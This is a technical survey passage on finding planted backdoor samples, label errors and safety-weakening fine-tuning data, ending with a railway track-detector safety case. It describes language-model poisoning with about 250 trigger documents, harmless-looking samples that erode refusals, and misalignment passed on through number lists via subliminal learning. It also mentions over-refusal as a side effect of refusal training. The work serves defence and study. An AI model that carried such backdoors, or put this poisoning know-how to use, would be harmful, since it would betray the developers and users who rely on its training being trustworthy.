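All these methods face a more basic objection from *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), which argues that nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

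They support this with two examples from ImageNet. In the first, they added hats to some of the cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then tended to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. But a dataset could also contain many cats in hats without anyone planting them. In the second example, they left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a picture was still enough to make the network classify it as "tennis ball", as if the network had a backdoor.

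The objection is convincing about detection in general, since the same dataset could come from an attacker or an honest photographer, and developers cannot tell which from the dataset alone. They may still have other evidence, such as records of who supplied each image. The distinction also matters less for safety than it seems, because a network that misreads stop signs with a common sticker is dangerous whether or not somebody intended it. However, the remedy differs. Developers should remove planted samples, but for a natural pattern they should usually collect images that break the link between the pattern and the wrong label, such as correctly labeled images of stop signs with the sticker.

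Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as the change in the network's output, on images with the feature, when one more training image with that feature joins the set:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

g(k) is the average output for images with the feature after training on k such images. They argue that if the trigger is not the strongest feature, some natural feature would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one.

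These strengths were estimated by training 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and working out how much each training image affects the output for every other image. Planted images are assumed to support one another strongly, so the method searches for groups of images that do. It is provably correct if this assumption holds, the estimates are accurate enough and the search finds the best group. The exact search takes too long, so the experiments used an approximation without this guarantee.

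The approximation still worked well. In one attack, which mislabelled 1.5% of the images, the poisoned network classified only 20% of trigger images correctly. Removing the 10% of images with the highest scores raised this to 85%. Activation clustering left it at 20%, and spectral signatures raised it only to 31%, far less than Tran and colleagues' results would suggest. Khaddaj and colleagues used a different network and their own implementation of spectral signatures, which may explain the difference. Spectral signatures did much better against some attacks that left the labels correct, in one case raising accuracy on trigger images from 42% to 86%.

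The assumption failed in one of the eight attacks. With 5% of the images planted, half the dataset already contained so many of them that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets solved the problem. However, Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose it because they knew which images were planted. They give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong natural feature. In a clean traffic-sign dataset, the strongest feature might be a rare sign, and removing the top 10% could delete most of its images.

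Each method thus replaces the impossible general task with an assumption:

| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Planted and genuine embeddings lie far apart compared with the variation within each group |
| Activation clustering | Planted samples form a distinct and smaller cluster |
| Conformal test | Trusted data exists, and the attack replaces all the plausible labels with the attacker's |
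| Confusion training | A small clean set exists, and the network still learns the trigger when random labels obscure everything else |
| Strongest feature | No natural feature in the same number of images affects the network more |

Attackers who know which assumption a defence relies on can adapt to it. A safety case that uses one of these methods should therefore state the assumption and give evidence for it, instead of claiming that the dataset contains no planted samples.

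### Why a low percentage is weak reassurance

A small residual error rate is usually reassuring for ordinary label errors, but much less so for planted samples, because the number an attacker needs may hardly depend on the size of the dataset. The best evidence comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, which taught it to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

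The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Increasing the clean samples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of planted samples the attack needed.

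This is probably because planted samples act like systematic label errors. The trigger does not occur in clean samples, so every sample that contains it has the wrong label, however much clean data the developers add.

The experiments used backdoors that produce gibberish, which is easy to measure but less dangerous than many other behaviours. More complex behaviours may need more samples. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted at this early stage survive later safety training. The figure of 250 is not an estimate of how many images an attacker would need for a traffic-sign classifier, although the reason for the pattern probably applies to such classifiers too.

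If the number of poisoned samples an attack needs is roughly constant, a percentage limit becomes weaker as datasets grow. A requirement that less than 0.1% of the training text be poisoned would allow about 155,000 documents of average length in the largest dataset, some 600 times as many as the attack needed. Random checks have the same weakness. If 250 of 5 million traffic-sign images are planted, a reviewer who examines 10,000 random images has a 61% chance of seeing none of them. The reviewer would need to examine about 60,000 images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

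Spectral signatures require a larger separation between planted and clean samples as the planted share falls. Adding clean data may therefore make planted samples harder to detect without making the attack much more difficult.

A better guarantee would state how many planted samples a system can tolerate. Khaddaj and colleagues discuss an approach by Levine and Feizi that does this. It splits the dataset into separate parts, trains one network on each, and lets the networks vote, so each planted sample can affect only one network. If 80 of 101 networks vote "stop" and 21 vote "speed limit", 29 planted samples could at worst narrow the vote to 51 against 50, and the result would still be "stop". The guarantee requires no trusted data and no assumption about the trigger, but each network trains on only about 1% of the dataset, which may include no examples of a rare sign. To tolerate 250 planted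 samples, the developers would need more than 500 networks, each trained on an even smaller share of the data.

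## Finding fine-tuning samples that weaken a language model's safety

Samples that nobody planted can also make a language model less safe. After the model's main training, developers fine-tune it on prompts paired with good responses, and some of these pairs teach it to refuse dangerous requests. A company that wants the model for its own purpose, such as answering maintenance questions, often fine-tunes it again on its own data, which can weaken the refusals.

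The usual first check is a content filter. A moderation classifier, often a language model itself, estimates whether each sample contains hate speech, instructions for violence or anything else on a fixed list. The filter needs no access to the model being fine-tuned, and a reviewer can usually see why it flagged a sample. However, it checks only what the text contains, which may have little to do with what the model learns from it.

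### Ordinary exercises that weaken refusals

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for harmful samples in two general instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, after removing pairs with openly harmful content. Their model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, at first complied with none of 520 harmful test requests. They also took ten requests about illegal activities from an existing set of harmful examples and paired each once with a compliant answer and once with a safe one. For every pair z in the datasets, they calculated the gradient g(z) of the loss on the first ten tokens of the response, which often show whether the model is refusing. The score compares this gradient with the average gradients of the two sets of answers:

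score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

The first term is the TracIn product for a single training step. A high score means that training on z pushes the model towards the compliant answers and away from the safe ones. He and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which picks the samples whose hidden state (the embedding at the last token) is most similar to that of a compliant answer. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 samples and counted how often it fully complied with the test requests:

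| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random samples | 13% | 8% |
| 100 samples chosen by gradient | 67% | 53% |
| 100 samples chosen by hidden state | 71% | 32% |
| The whole dataset | 35% | 45% |

Training on 100 openly harmful samples gave 66%, so the harmless-looking samples from Alpaca did as much damage. Most of the selected samples were lists or mathematics exercises. One likely reason is that compliant answers to harmful requests also often start as a numbered list, so both kinds of sample train the model to begin its answers the same way.

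The comparison with safe answers was essential. When He and colleagues left out this second term, the 100 highest-scoring Dolly samples led to 5% compliance and the 100 lowest-scoring ones to 48%, the reverse of the intended ranking. With both terms, the figures were 53% and 17.5%. Even then, the lowest-scoring samples did about twice as much damage as random ones, so a low score is not evidence that a sample is safe.

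These experiments are direct evidence that training a model on only the 100 selected samples, five times each, causes harm. In the full dataset, thousands of other samples dilute them. Deleting every list and mathematics exercise would also make the model lose useful skills, so adding examples of refusals may be better than removing the selected samples.

### From unsafe answers back to the data

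A developer whose fine-tuned model has started to give unsafe answers can use those answers as the starting point. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, collect unsafe outputs in a target set and rank the training samples by their influence on it. In its basic form, the score is the average similarity between the gradient of a training sample and the gradients of the m target texts:

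score(z) = (1/m) · Σ cos(g(z), g(t_j))

The cosine compares only the directions of two gradients, which keeps long texts with large gradients from dominating the ranking. Developers don't need a list of forbidden subjects, because the target set defines what they are looking for. However, they find only samples that resemble the target set. If nobody has yet seen the model give dangerous advice about medicines, the set contains no such advice, and the search can miss samples that encourage it.

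Most tokens in an unsafe text are harmless, such as "the", "first" or a correct fact, and their contribution to the gradient can obscure that of the unsafe content. Suppose a gradient has only two components, one for unsafe content and one for fluent writing. The target text has the gradient (1, 3), a harmless training sample has (0, 3), and an unsafe sample in a different style has (2, 1). The harmless sample has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the target and the unsafe one only 0.71, so the harmless sample wrongly ranks higher. If one could remove 90% of the fluency component from all three gradients, the cosine similarities would be 0.29 for the harmless sample and 0.97 for the unsafe one.

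Pan and colleagues first worked around the noise by changing the targets. For jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, they used a moderation classifier to pick a few clearly unsafe training samples and ranked the rest by their similarity to those. However, this relies on the classifier that the method was meant to replace. The later version, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, instead reduces the contribution of neutral tokens in both the training samples and the targets. It reports better results than methods based mostly on moderation classifiers, both for jailbreaks and for gender bias.

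The first version measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. It beat the best classifiers by up to 7.5% for jailbreaks and 44.1% for gender bias, which moderation classifiers rarely cover. For a random ranking, this area equals the share of unsafe samples. The paper states that this share is below 0.025%, but its counts give about 0.2%, which makes the task considerably easier than stated.

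Models retrained on the filtered data were safer, evidence that most label audits lack. But the test sets held only 30 and 20 prompts, so one changed answer moves a result by 3 to 5 percentage points. A separate benchmark, *DATE-LM* (2025), found an effect in the same direction. In at least one of its settings, removing the 30 samples that an attribution method ranked highest made models safer than removing the 30 that the moderation model WildGuard ranked highest.

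### Projecting responses onto a trait

Calculating gradients for millions of samples takes a lot of computation. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, uses the network's internal activations instead. To find the vector for a trait such as sycophancy, the researchers prompt a model to answer the same questions with and without the trait. The persona vector v is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers.

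To screen a dataset, they project the activations for each response onto v, then subtract the projection of the answer that the model itself would have given to the same prompt:

Δ = (a(response in the dataset) − a(model's own response)) · v / ‖v‖

The subtraction matters because some prompts call for the trait in any answer. If a user asks for a villain's speech, the response in the dataset might project to 4.1 and the model's own to 3.9. The difference is only 0.2, so training on this sample would hardly change the model. If a flattering reply in the dataset projects to 1.5 and the model's own reply to −0.5, the difference is 2.0, and training on the sample would push the model towards the trait. The drawback is that the model must first answer every prompt in the dataset.

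Chen, Arditi and colleagues tested the flags by fine-tuning a model separately on three sets of samples from a large collection of real conversations with chatbots: those with the highest differences, those with the lowest and a random set. The samples with the highest differences strengthened the trait more than the random ones, even after another language model had removed those that openly showed the trait. The remaining samples included some unexpected kinds, such as responses that answered vague requests anyway, which made the model more likely to invent facts.

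This shows that the score can find harm that a content filter misses. The experiment doesn't measure recall, because it compares only the top and bottom of the ranking. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) likewise reports samples whose effect on safety is hard to see from their text, and uses the layers of the network that respond most to safety to find them.

An influence calculation can also target a trait direction. *Concept Influence* (2026) applies this to emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on data such as bad medical advice or insecure code makes a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. On four such datasets, filtering by influence on the trait changed a judge's rating of how "evil" the model was more than filtering by three other attribution methods did. These datasets consist largely of deliberately bad samples, so they are an easier test than ordinary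 data.

### When removing flagged samples changes little

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), compared several detectors by retraining. They first built an easy case from 6,000 samples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method removed the 6,000 samples it ranked as most suspicious, and the retrained model then answered eight questions 100 times each:

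| Method | Risky samples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 71% | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activation shifts | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe (a linear classifier on activations) | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model that reads each sample | 97% | 0.0% |

Each method removed as many samples as there were risky ones, so the middle column gives both precision and recall. Filtering with influence functions removed slightly more of the risky samples than filtering with activation shifts, but the retrained model gave twice as many misaligned answers. The two methods must have left different samples in the data, or the retraining runs differed by chance. Either way, recall alone is a poor guide to how much safer the model becomes.

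The language model did better here because bad financial advice is easy to recognise by reading it. A reader would find nothing wrong with the lists and mathematics exercises. The choice between a content filter and a method based on the model's internals therefore depends on whether the fault is visible, which developers seldom know beforehand. Running both takes more resources but covers both possibilities.

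Rosser and Lee then studied seven behaviours that the open model OLMo 3 7B seemed to learn from 25,000 samples of real fine-tuning data. Removing the 10% of samples ranked highest for a behaviour generally reduced it no more than removing a random 10%. For example, only about 0.2% of the samples contain a phrase telling users that their feelings are "valid", but removing the top-ranked 10% did not make the model say this less often. Training only on coding problems also produced most of the seven behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them as part of a general assistant character, and that almost any fine-tuning brings this character out.

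They trained a small add-on to the network, using about 1% of the full dataset, so the finding may not hold for complete training runs. If it does hold, a detector can correctly identify the samples that show a behaviour and still be useless for removing that behaviour.

Refusal of harmful requests was the exception, since removing the flagged samples did reduce it. The samples that teach refusal contain dangerous requests, so a content filter that checks only the request would delete them and make the model less safe.

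### Removing, swapping or rewriting

A harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 7B allows a comparison of dispositions on real data. The model's developers had used direct preference optimisation, a form of fine-tuning on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. After this step, the model complied with certain harmful requests that it had refused before. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, found the behaviour by comparing how test prompts and preference pairs change the activations. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution*, an account of this approach from a company that studies the internals of neural networks, gives the effect of three remedies:

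| Remedy | Reduction in the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Remove the flagged pairs | 63% |
| Swap "better" and "worse" in the flagged pairs | 78% |
| Leave out the data sources with the most flagged pairs | 84% |

Goodfire takes the success of swapping labels as a sign that many pairs were mislabelled. They may have been, but this is weak evidence, because removing a pair only ends its influence on the model, while swapping its labels reverses that influence. Swapping should therefore have a larger effect even if the original labels were defensible. A reviewer could settle whether the pairs were mislabelled by reading a random sample of those flagged. Leaving out whole sources worked best, perhaps because the detector had missed harmful pairs in them, but it also discards the good pairs from those sources.

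When each fine-tuning sample has a single response, there is nothing to swap, but developers can rewrite the response. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues used influence functions to select 2.5% of the training samples. They compared deleting these samples, doubling their weight, and rewriting their responses while keeping the prompts. Their main tests concerned abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no known answer. In all four models, rewriting the responses as abstentions made the models abstain more often, and rewriting them as confident answers made them abstain less often. Deleting the samples or doubling their weight had small effects, sometimes in the wrong direction.

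They repeated the comparison for safety refusals, but only with OLMo 2 7B. The table shows the score on harmful requests from one benchmark and the score on XSTest, which tests for needless refusals. Higher is better in both:

| Treatment of the selected 2.5% | Harmful requests | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Delete samples rated as weakening refusal | 78.4 | 51.6 |
| Rewrite those samples as refusals | 83.1 | 36.8 |
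| Rewrite samples rated as strengthening refusal | 88.0 | 25.2 |
| Rewrite random samples as refusals | 79.5 | 50.4 |

Deleting the samples labeled "harmful" did not raise the score. Rewriting them did, but rewriting the samples labeled "helpful" raised it more. The influence ranking thus seems to find samples that matter for refusal, but its labels are little help in choosing which ones to change.

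Teaching the model to refuse also made it refuse too much. On another set of harmless requests, the published score rises when Luo and colleagues teach the model to refuse and falls by half when they teach it to answer. A helpfulness score should do the reverse, so this column probably counts refusals, and if so, it shows the same side effect. Rewriting can also introduce the kind of error it is meant to fix. If a selected prompt is harmless, a refusal is the wrong response, and adding one puts a label error in the dataset. Each rewritten sample needs a response that suits its prompt, which takes more work than choosing from a list of standard refusals.

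Rewriting training responses does not always change the model's behavior. When Rosser and Lee removed all bold formatting from the responses, the retrained model used bold text as often as before.

Influence estimates can at least help reviewers decide where to look in a dataset of millions of samples. LoRIF, the compressed influence method from Li and colleagues, took about 14 minutes to search 3.8 million fine-tuning samples of a model with 70 billion weights for 1,000 queries, once the gradients were stored. The paper includes a safety audit as a case study, but a broader test gives better evidence of how far auditors can rely on the search. A language model rated how relevant the top-ranked sample was to each of 1,000 answers, and the average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. In a small model, LoRIF's estimates had a correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects of removing single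 samples. These results justify using the ranking to choose which samples reviewers read, but not to delete the top-ranked samples automatically.

Correct safety samples can have side effects. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) searched 200 correct training pairs, half of them refusals of harmful requests, for those whose main effect was not the intended one. Retraining without these pairs raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. However, the simple model of refusal used to score the pairs was right for 69.6% of a mixed set of prompts, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome, so the gain needs confirmation.

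### A trait hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, describe samples in which even a reader who knew what to look for would notice nothing, whereas such a reader might have noticed something in the flagged samples discussed so far. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out every response that contained anything except numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

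The same thing happened with a dangerous trait, misalignment, which the teacher had acquired through training on insecure code. The filter also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of a normal teacher. Cloud, Le and colleagues asked language models to find the trait in the data, but the models could not do so reliably.

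The effect depends on a condition that developers can check. It appeared when teacher and student started from the same model, or from closely matched ones, and mostly disappeared when they did not. A short calculation shows why the shared start matters. Let the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by a small amount Δ_T. The student trains to match the teacher's output on some input x, with half the squared difference as its loss. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ_T, and one training step of size η moves the student by

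Δ_S ≈ η JᵀJ Δ_T

The product of the two shifts is

Δ_T · Δ_S ≈ η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input x is. If the teacher acquired its trait in a single small step, training the student to imitate the teacher on lists of numbers also moves the student towards the trait, or at worst leaves it unchanged. If the student has a different starting point, its derivatives differ and the inequality no longer follows. The proof explains the effect but does not guarantee it, because it covers one small step on the teacher's full output, whereas the experiments used many steps on sampled text.

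*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced the transfer to a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. Excluding these tokens from the loss removed most of the effect, and rephrasing the prompts was often enough to suppress it. Finding the tokens might help detect the transfer, but it requires a second teacher with a different preference, so developers have to suspect a particular trait first. They can't make this comparison for a dataset from an unknown model.

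The most practical safeguard is to record which model generated each sample. If that model shares an origin with the model being trained, developers can test the generating model for unwanted traits or regenerate the responses with an unrelated model. Inspecting samples individually cannot replace this record, because each list of numbers is sound under any labelling rule.

### Obstacle detectors and medical devices

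Most of these results concern whether a language model does what a user asks. A train's obstacle detector takes no requests, so the compliance rates above don't apply to it. But like a language model, it may lose earlier skills through further training, even when the new data is sound. This could be why the person detector scored lower on new railway scenes after training on OSDaR23, though the drop has other possible explanations.

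A network that classifies X-rays is in the same position as the obstacle detector. A medical device that contains a fine-tuned language model, for instance to summarise patient records, is closer to the chat models, but its developers would still need a different target set. A benchmark of malicious requests does not test whether the model leaves an allergy out of a summary, so the developers would have to collect clinically dangerous summaries and trace those back to the training data.

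Subliminal learning could also occur outside language models, because the calculation holds for any network trained by gradient steps. Cloud, Le and colleagues found it in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The student was trained only on images of random noise, to match three extra outputs of the teacher that had nothing to do with digits. It still recognised more than half of the real digits correctly if it had started from the same weights as the teacher.

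Developers of a railway detector could meet this condition without noticing. Many detectors start from the same published weights, and a labelling tool built from those weights may suggest the boxes used to train the next detector. The experiments do not show that boxes can pass on a hidden weakness the way the digit classifier's detailed numerical outputs did, and mistakes in the suggested boxes are a more obvious danger. To test for a hidden weakness, the developers could train one detector from the labelling tool's starting weights and another from unrelated weights, using the same suggested boxes for both. If the first misses more people at night over several runs, but the two do equally well when trained on hand-drawn boxes, the shared starting weights are the likely cause.

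## A safety argument for a train's track detector

Anyone who wants to run a driverless train has to convince an independent assessor that it is safe enough, and a list of flagged samples is not sufficient evidence. The partners in safe.trAIn, a German project that included the developers of ECS and QI², worked on how to use such findings in a safety case. Röhrig (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, lists sixteen partners, including Siemens, Fraunhofer and three TÜV inspection companies. They worked together from January 2022 to March 2025.

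Meller and colleagues point out that driverless metros have run for more than ten years, but only in closed environments. A regional train runs on open lines, where people, fallen trees and cars can be on the track. The project wanted a system overall as good as a human driver. In a keynote in April 2025, Marc Zeller of Siemens put the target at a failure probability of about 1%, so the system may miss about one in 100 obstacles, a recall of about 99%.

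The track detector is one component of this system. It takes a camera image and returns a mask in which each pixel is 1 if it shows the track and 0 otherwise. Other components detect people and objects, and the system needs the track's position to decide which of them are in the train's way. If the mask leaves out a stretch of track, the system could treat a person standing there as safely beside the line.

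The usual score for a mask is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true mask divided by the number in at least one of them. This score depends mostly on the track just in front of the train. On a straight, level line, the share of track pixels beyond a distance D is (d₀/D)², where d₀ is the distance to the nearest visible point of the track. If d₀ is 10 metres, only 1% of the track pixels are beyond 100 metres. An otherwise perfect mask that stops at 100 metres therefore has an IoU of 99%, although the project required a detection range of 600 metres, according to TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*.

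### From a concern to a true-or-false test

The project built its safety argument on a method from Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*. An AI safety concern is a weakness specific to AI that may make a system less safe, such as poor robustness or inaccurate labels. The method has four steps:

1. A team of AI, safety and railway experts lists the concerns that apply. For example, problems with synthetic data matter only if the developers use such data.
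2. The team breaks each concern down into goals that are specific enough to measure.
3. For each goal, it writes verifiable requirements, which the evidence either meets or fails.
4. The developers apply metrics and countermeasures, and repeat this until every requirement is met.

A verifiable requirement can be a numerical threshold or a procedure. To address poor design choices, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest requiring at least n independent experts to review and approve the reasons for the design. They keep a table with one row for each combination of concern, development stage, requirement and countermeasure. An assessor can filter this table to quickly see which concerns have no evidence.

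The argument holds only if the list of concerns is complete, the goals together cover each concern, and the requirements test the goals. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that something may get lost when a team breaks a concern into goals. They also write that dealing with all the concerns gives no estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm. The method therefore can't show that the system meets the 1% target. That requires testing the whole system. On a keynote slide that compares safety requirements with machine-learning metrics, Zeller asks, "Is this really 'evidence'? For what?"

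### Five requirements for the labels

Schnitzer and colleagues work through the concern "inaccurate data labels" for the track detector. They note that networks tolerate random label errors better than systematic ones, and that the exact effect of wrong labels is still an open problem. They therefore want to control random errors and eliminate systematic ones. They divide the concern into three goals with five requirements:

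| Goal | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A sound labelling process | The process follows established quality guidelines | Documentation of the process |
| A sound labelling process | Annotators know the labelling guideline | Results of a knowledge test |
| Tested accuracy and effect of the labels | A person reviews more than x% of the labels | Report on the review |
| Tested accuracy and effect of the labels | Performance differs by at most ε between a model trained on accurate labels and one trained on inaccurate labels | Test results of both models |
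| Automatic detection and resolution | Developers exclude every image that scores below a threshold v on a confident-learning metric, or a person revises it | Record of what happened to each such image |

The first goal is sensible because annotators can interpret the same task differently. One may mark only the metal rails, while another marks the whole track structure, including the sleepers. A guideline should specify which to mark before annotation starts. Schnitzer and colleagues also recommend separate roles for annotators and independent reviewers.

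To meet the last requirement, confident learning has to turn its comparison of labels and predictions into one score per image. Schnitzer and colleagues do not specify the metric for this score, but mention that the metric's quality depends on the network that makes the predictions.

### How bad labels can meet the requirements

Developers could meet the requirements on process, review and detection and still have a badly labelled dataset. A knowledge test catches annotators who have not read the guideline, but it can't catch a fault in the guideline. If the guideline doesn't cover track under snow, every annotator may pass the test and then leave the same stretches unlabelled.

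The review requirement specifies how many labels a person has to check, but not how many may be wrong. Schnitzer and colleagues consider a report sufficient if it proves that reviewers checked x% of the data. If the reviewers found errors in 30% of the masks they checked and corrected them, the report would meet the requirement even though about 30% of the unchecked masks would still be wrong. A limit on the error rate in the checked sample would solve this problem.

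The detection requirement has a similar gap. Developers meet it by dealing with every flagged image, however few images the threshold v flags. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 images score below 0.5 and none score below 0.01. Developers would have to deal with 2,000 images if they set v to 0.5, but could meet the requirement without looking at any if they set it to 0.01. The choice of threshold therefore needs its own justification, such as a measured recall at that value.

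If the metric averages over the whole image, a mask that omits all the track beyond 100 metres hardly affects the score, because that track covers so few pixels. A better metric would give distant track more weight, or score each distance range separately.

Developers may also exclude a flagged image without anyone looking at it. If the network has low confidence on night scenes, many correctly labelled night images could score below the threshold. Excluding them would meet the requirement on labels but worsen insufficient data representation, another concern on the project's list.

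Schnitzer and colleagues want to eliminate systematic errors, but these are the hardest errors to rule out with these requirements. Confident learning misses errors that annotators make consistently, and so do independent reviewers who share the annotators' misunderstanding. A better check on the guideline would be to have a second team label a few hundred images from a description of the detector's purpose, without seeing the guideline.

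### Comparing accurate and degraded labels

The fourth requirement addresses harm directly. Developers take a set of accurately labelled images, make a copy and deliberately worsen its labels. They train one model on each version, with the same architecture and starting weights, and test both on separate images with accurate labels. The requirement is

|PI(F_acc) − PI(F_inacc)| ≤ ε

Here F_acc and F_inacc are the two models, and PI is the performance indicator, in this case the mean IoU.

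This is a controlled experiment on the effect of wrong labels, and most tools for finding label errors lack one. However, it covers only the errors that the developers simulate. In Vorontsov and Kadoury's experiments with brain tumours, shifted outlines could do far more damage than random distortions, so a test with only random distortions would have underestimated the possible harm.

The mean IoU can also hide a dangerous effect. Suppose the degraded labels leave out all the track beyond 100 metres, and the second model learns to do the same. Its IoU for the track would be only about one percentage point lower, so it would meet a limit of 2 points. Two equally bad models would also meet the requirement. Developers need to set a minimum performance as well as a maximum difference, and they should measure both separately for distant track, night scenes and switches.

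Even a well-designed comparison does not show how many errors the real dataset contains. Developers can make it more useful by repeating it with different shares of wrong labels, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and with the most harmful pattern of errors they can think of. The results would show the highest error rate at which the loss is still acceptable. The developers would then have to show that the real error rate is lower.

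Schnitzer and colleagues advise that the compared datasets should be alike in other respects, such as weather, and large enough for statistically significant results. They say they do not claim these metrics are sufficient to show that the concern is absent. Their aim was to illustrate the method, so they give no values for x, ε or v and report no measurements from the track detector.

### Putting a limit on the remaining errors

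A random check of the unflagged samples can provide the missing error rate. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 masks and a detector flags 2,000 of them. Reviewers confirm that 1,500 of these are wrong and correct them. They then check a random 3,000 of the 98,000 unflagged masks and find no errors.

If a share p of the unflagged masks were wrong, the probability of finding none in the sample would be about

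(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The developers can therefore be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the unflagged masks, or about 98, are wrong. This also gives a lower limit for recall. The detector found 1,500 errors and missed at most 98, so its recall is at least 1,500/1,598, or about 94%.

The reviewers looked at 5,000 masks in total, or 5% of the dataset. Reporting what they found is much better evidence than reporting only that they reviewed 5%. If they had found one wrong mask in the random sample, the upper limit on wrong masks in the dataset would have been about 0.16%, or 155 masks. With three wrong masks, it would have been about 0.26%, or 253. To support a stricter limit, such as 0.01%, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 masks without finding an error.

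The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong mask they see. If they notice only 80% of them, the limit rises from 98 masks to about 122. Developers can measure how reliable the reviewers are by mixing masks with known errors into the sample. This does not help when the labellers and reviewers share a misunderstanding. If both believe that snow-covered track needs no label, the reviewers will accept every mask that leaves it out, and the sample sets no limit on the number of such errors.

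A low average can also hide a dangerous cluster of errors. Suppose the dataset contains 60 images of switches under snow and all 60 masks are wrong. These are 0.06% of the unflagged masks, so they fit within the limit of 98. A random sample of 3,000 has a 15% chance of including none of them. A detector trained on this data could learn that a switch under snow is not track. For a group this small, the reviewers should check every image. For larger groups, they need a random sample from each.

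The developers first have to know which groups to check. In Fraunhofer's final report *Nachweis der Vertrauenswürdigkeit von KI-Methoden für den autonomen Schienenverkehr*, Weiß, Drabek and colleagues describe a search for groups on which a person detector performs unusually badly. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, labels each person in the dataset with attributes such as age and clothing. The SliceLine algorithm then looks for combinations of up to four attributes for which the detector performs much worse than average. On RailSem19, the team identified the five groups on which the project's person detector performed worst.

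Such groups are good places to look for label errors, because the team lists wrong labels as a possible cause of these weaknesses. But CLIP was poor at recognising subtle attributes, such as posture, in real images, so some groups may be wrong or missing. The search also relies on the existing boxes, so it misses anyone the annotators overlooked. For the track detector, developers would need attributes of the whole scene instead, such as snow, darkness or the number of tracks.

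### Estimating missed errors from two detectors

Capture-recapture is another way to estimate how many errors remain. Ecologists use it to count animals such as fish in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check how many in a second catch have marks. Developers can do the same with two detectors of label errors.

Suppose that reviewers confirm 400 errors among the flags of the first detector and 300 among those of the second, and that 200 errors are on both lists. The second detector found 200 of the 400 errors on the first list, which suggests a recall of 50%. If it also found half of all errors in the dataset, its 300 errors imply a total of 600:

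N ≈ (400 × 300) / 200 = 600

Together, the two detectors found 400 + 300 − 200 = 500 different errors, which leaves about 100 of the estimated 600 undetected. If the detectors err independently, the 95% confidence interval for the total number of errors is roughly 565 to 635.

This looks precise, but the estimate depends on the assumption of independence much more than on chance. Two detectors usually find the same errors easy. Take a dataset with 1,000 errors, half of them easy and half hard. Each detector finds 70% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, and within each half they work independently:

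| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dataset | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Found by the first detector | 350 | 50 | 400 |
| Found by the second detector | 350 | 50 | 400 |
| Found by both | 245 | 5 | 250 |

The formula gives 400 × 400/250 = 640 errors, although there are 1,000. The overlap consists almost entirely of easy errors, which makes both detectors look better than they are. If neither detector can find a certain kind of error, those errors don't affect the estimate, however many there are.

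Detectors that rely on the same information are the least suitable pair. ECS and QI² both start from the same distances between samples, and two versions of confident learning may both rely on networks that have learned the same mistakes. Such pairs find many of the same errors, so the estimated total comes out too low. If one detector mainly finds missing masks and the other mainly finds shifted outlines, they find few errors in common and the estimate comes out too high, which is less dangerous for a safety argument than an estimate that is too low.

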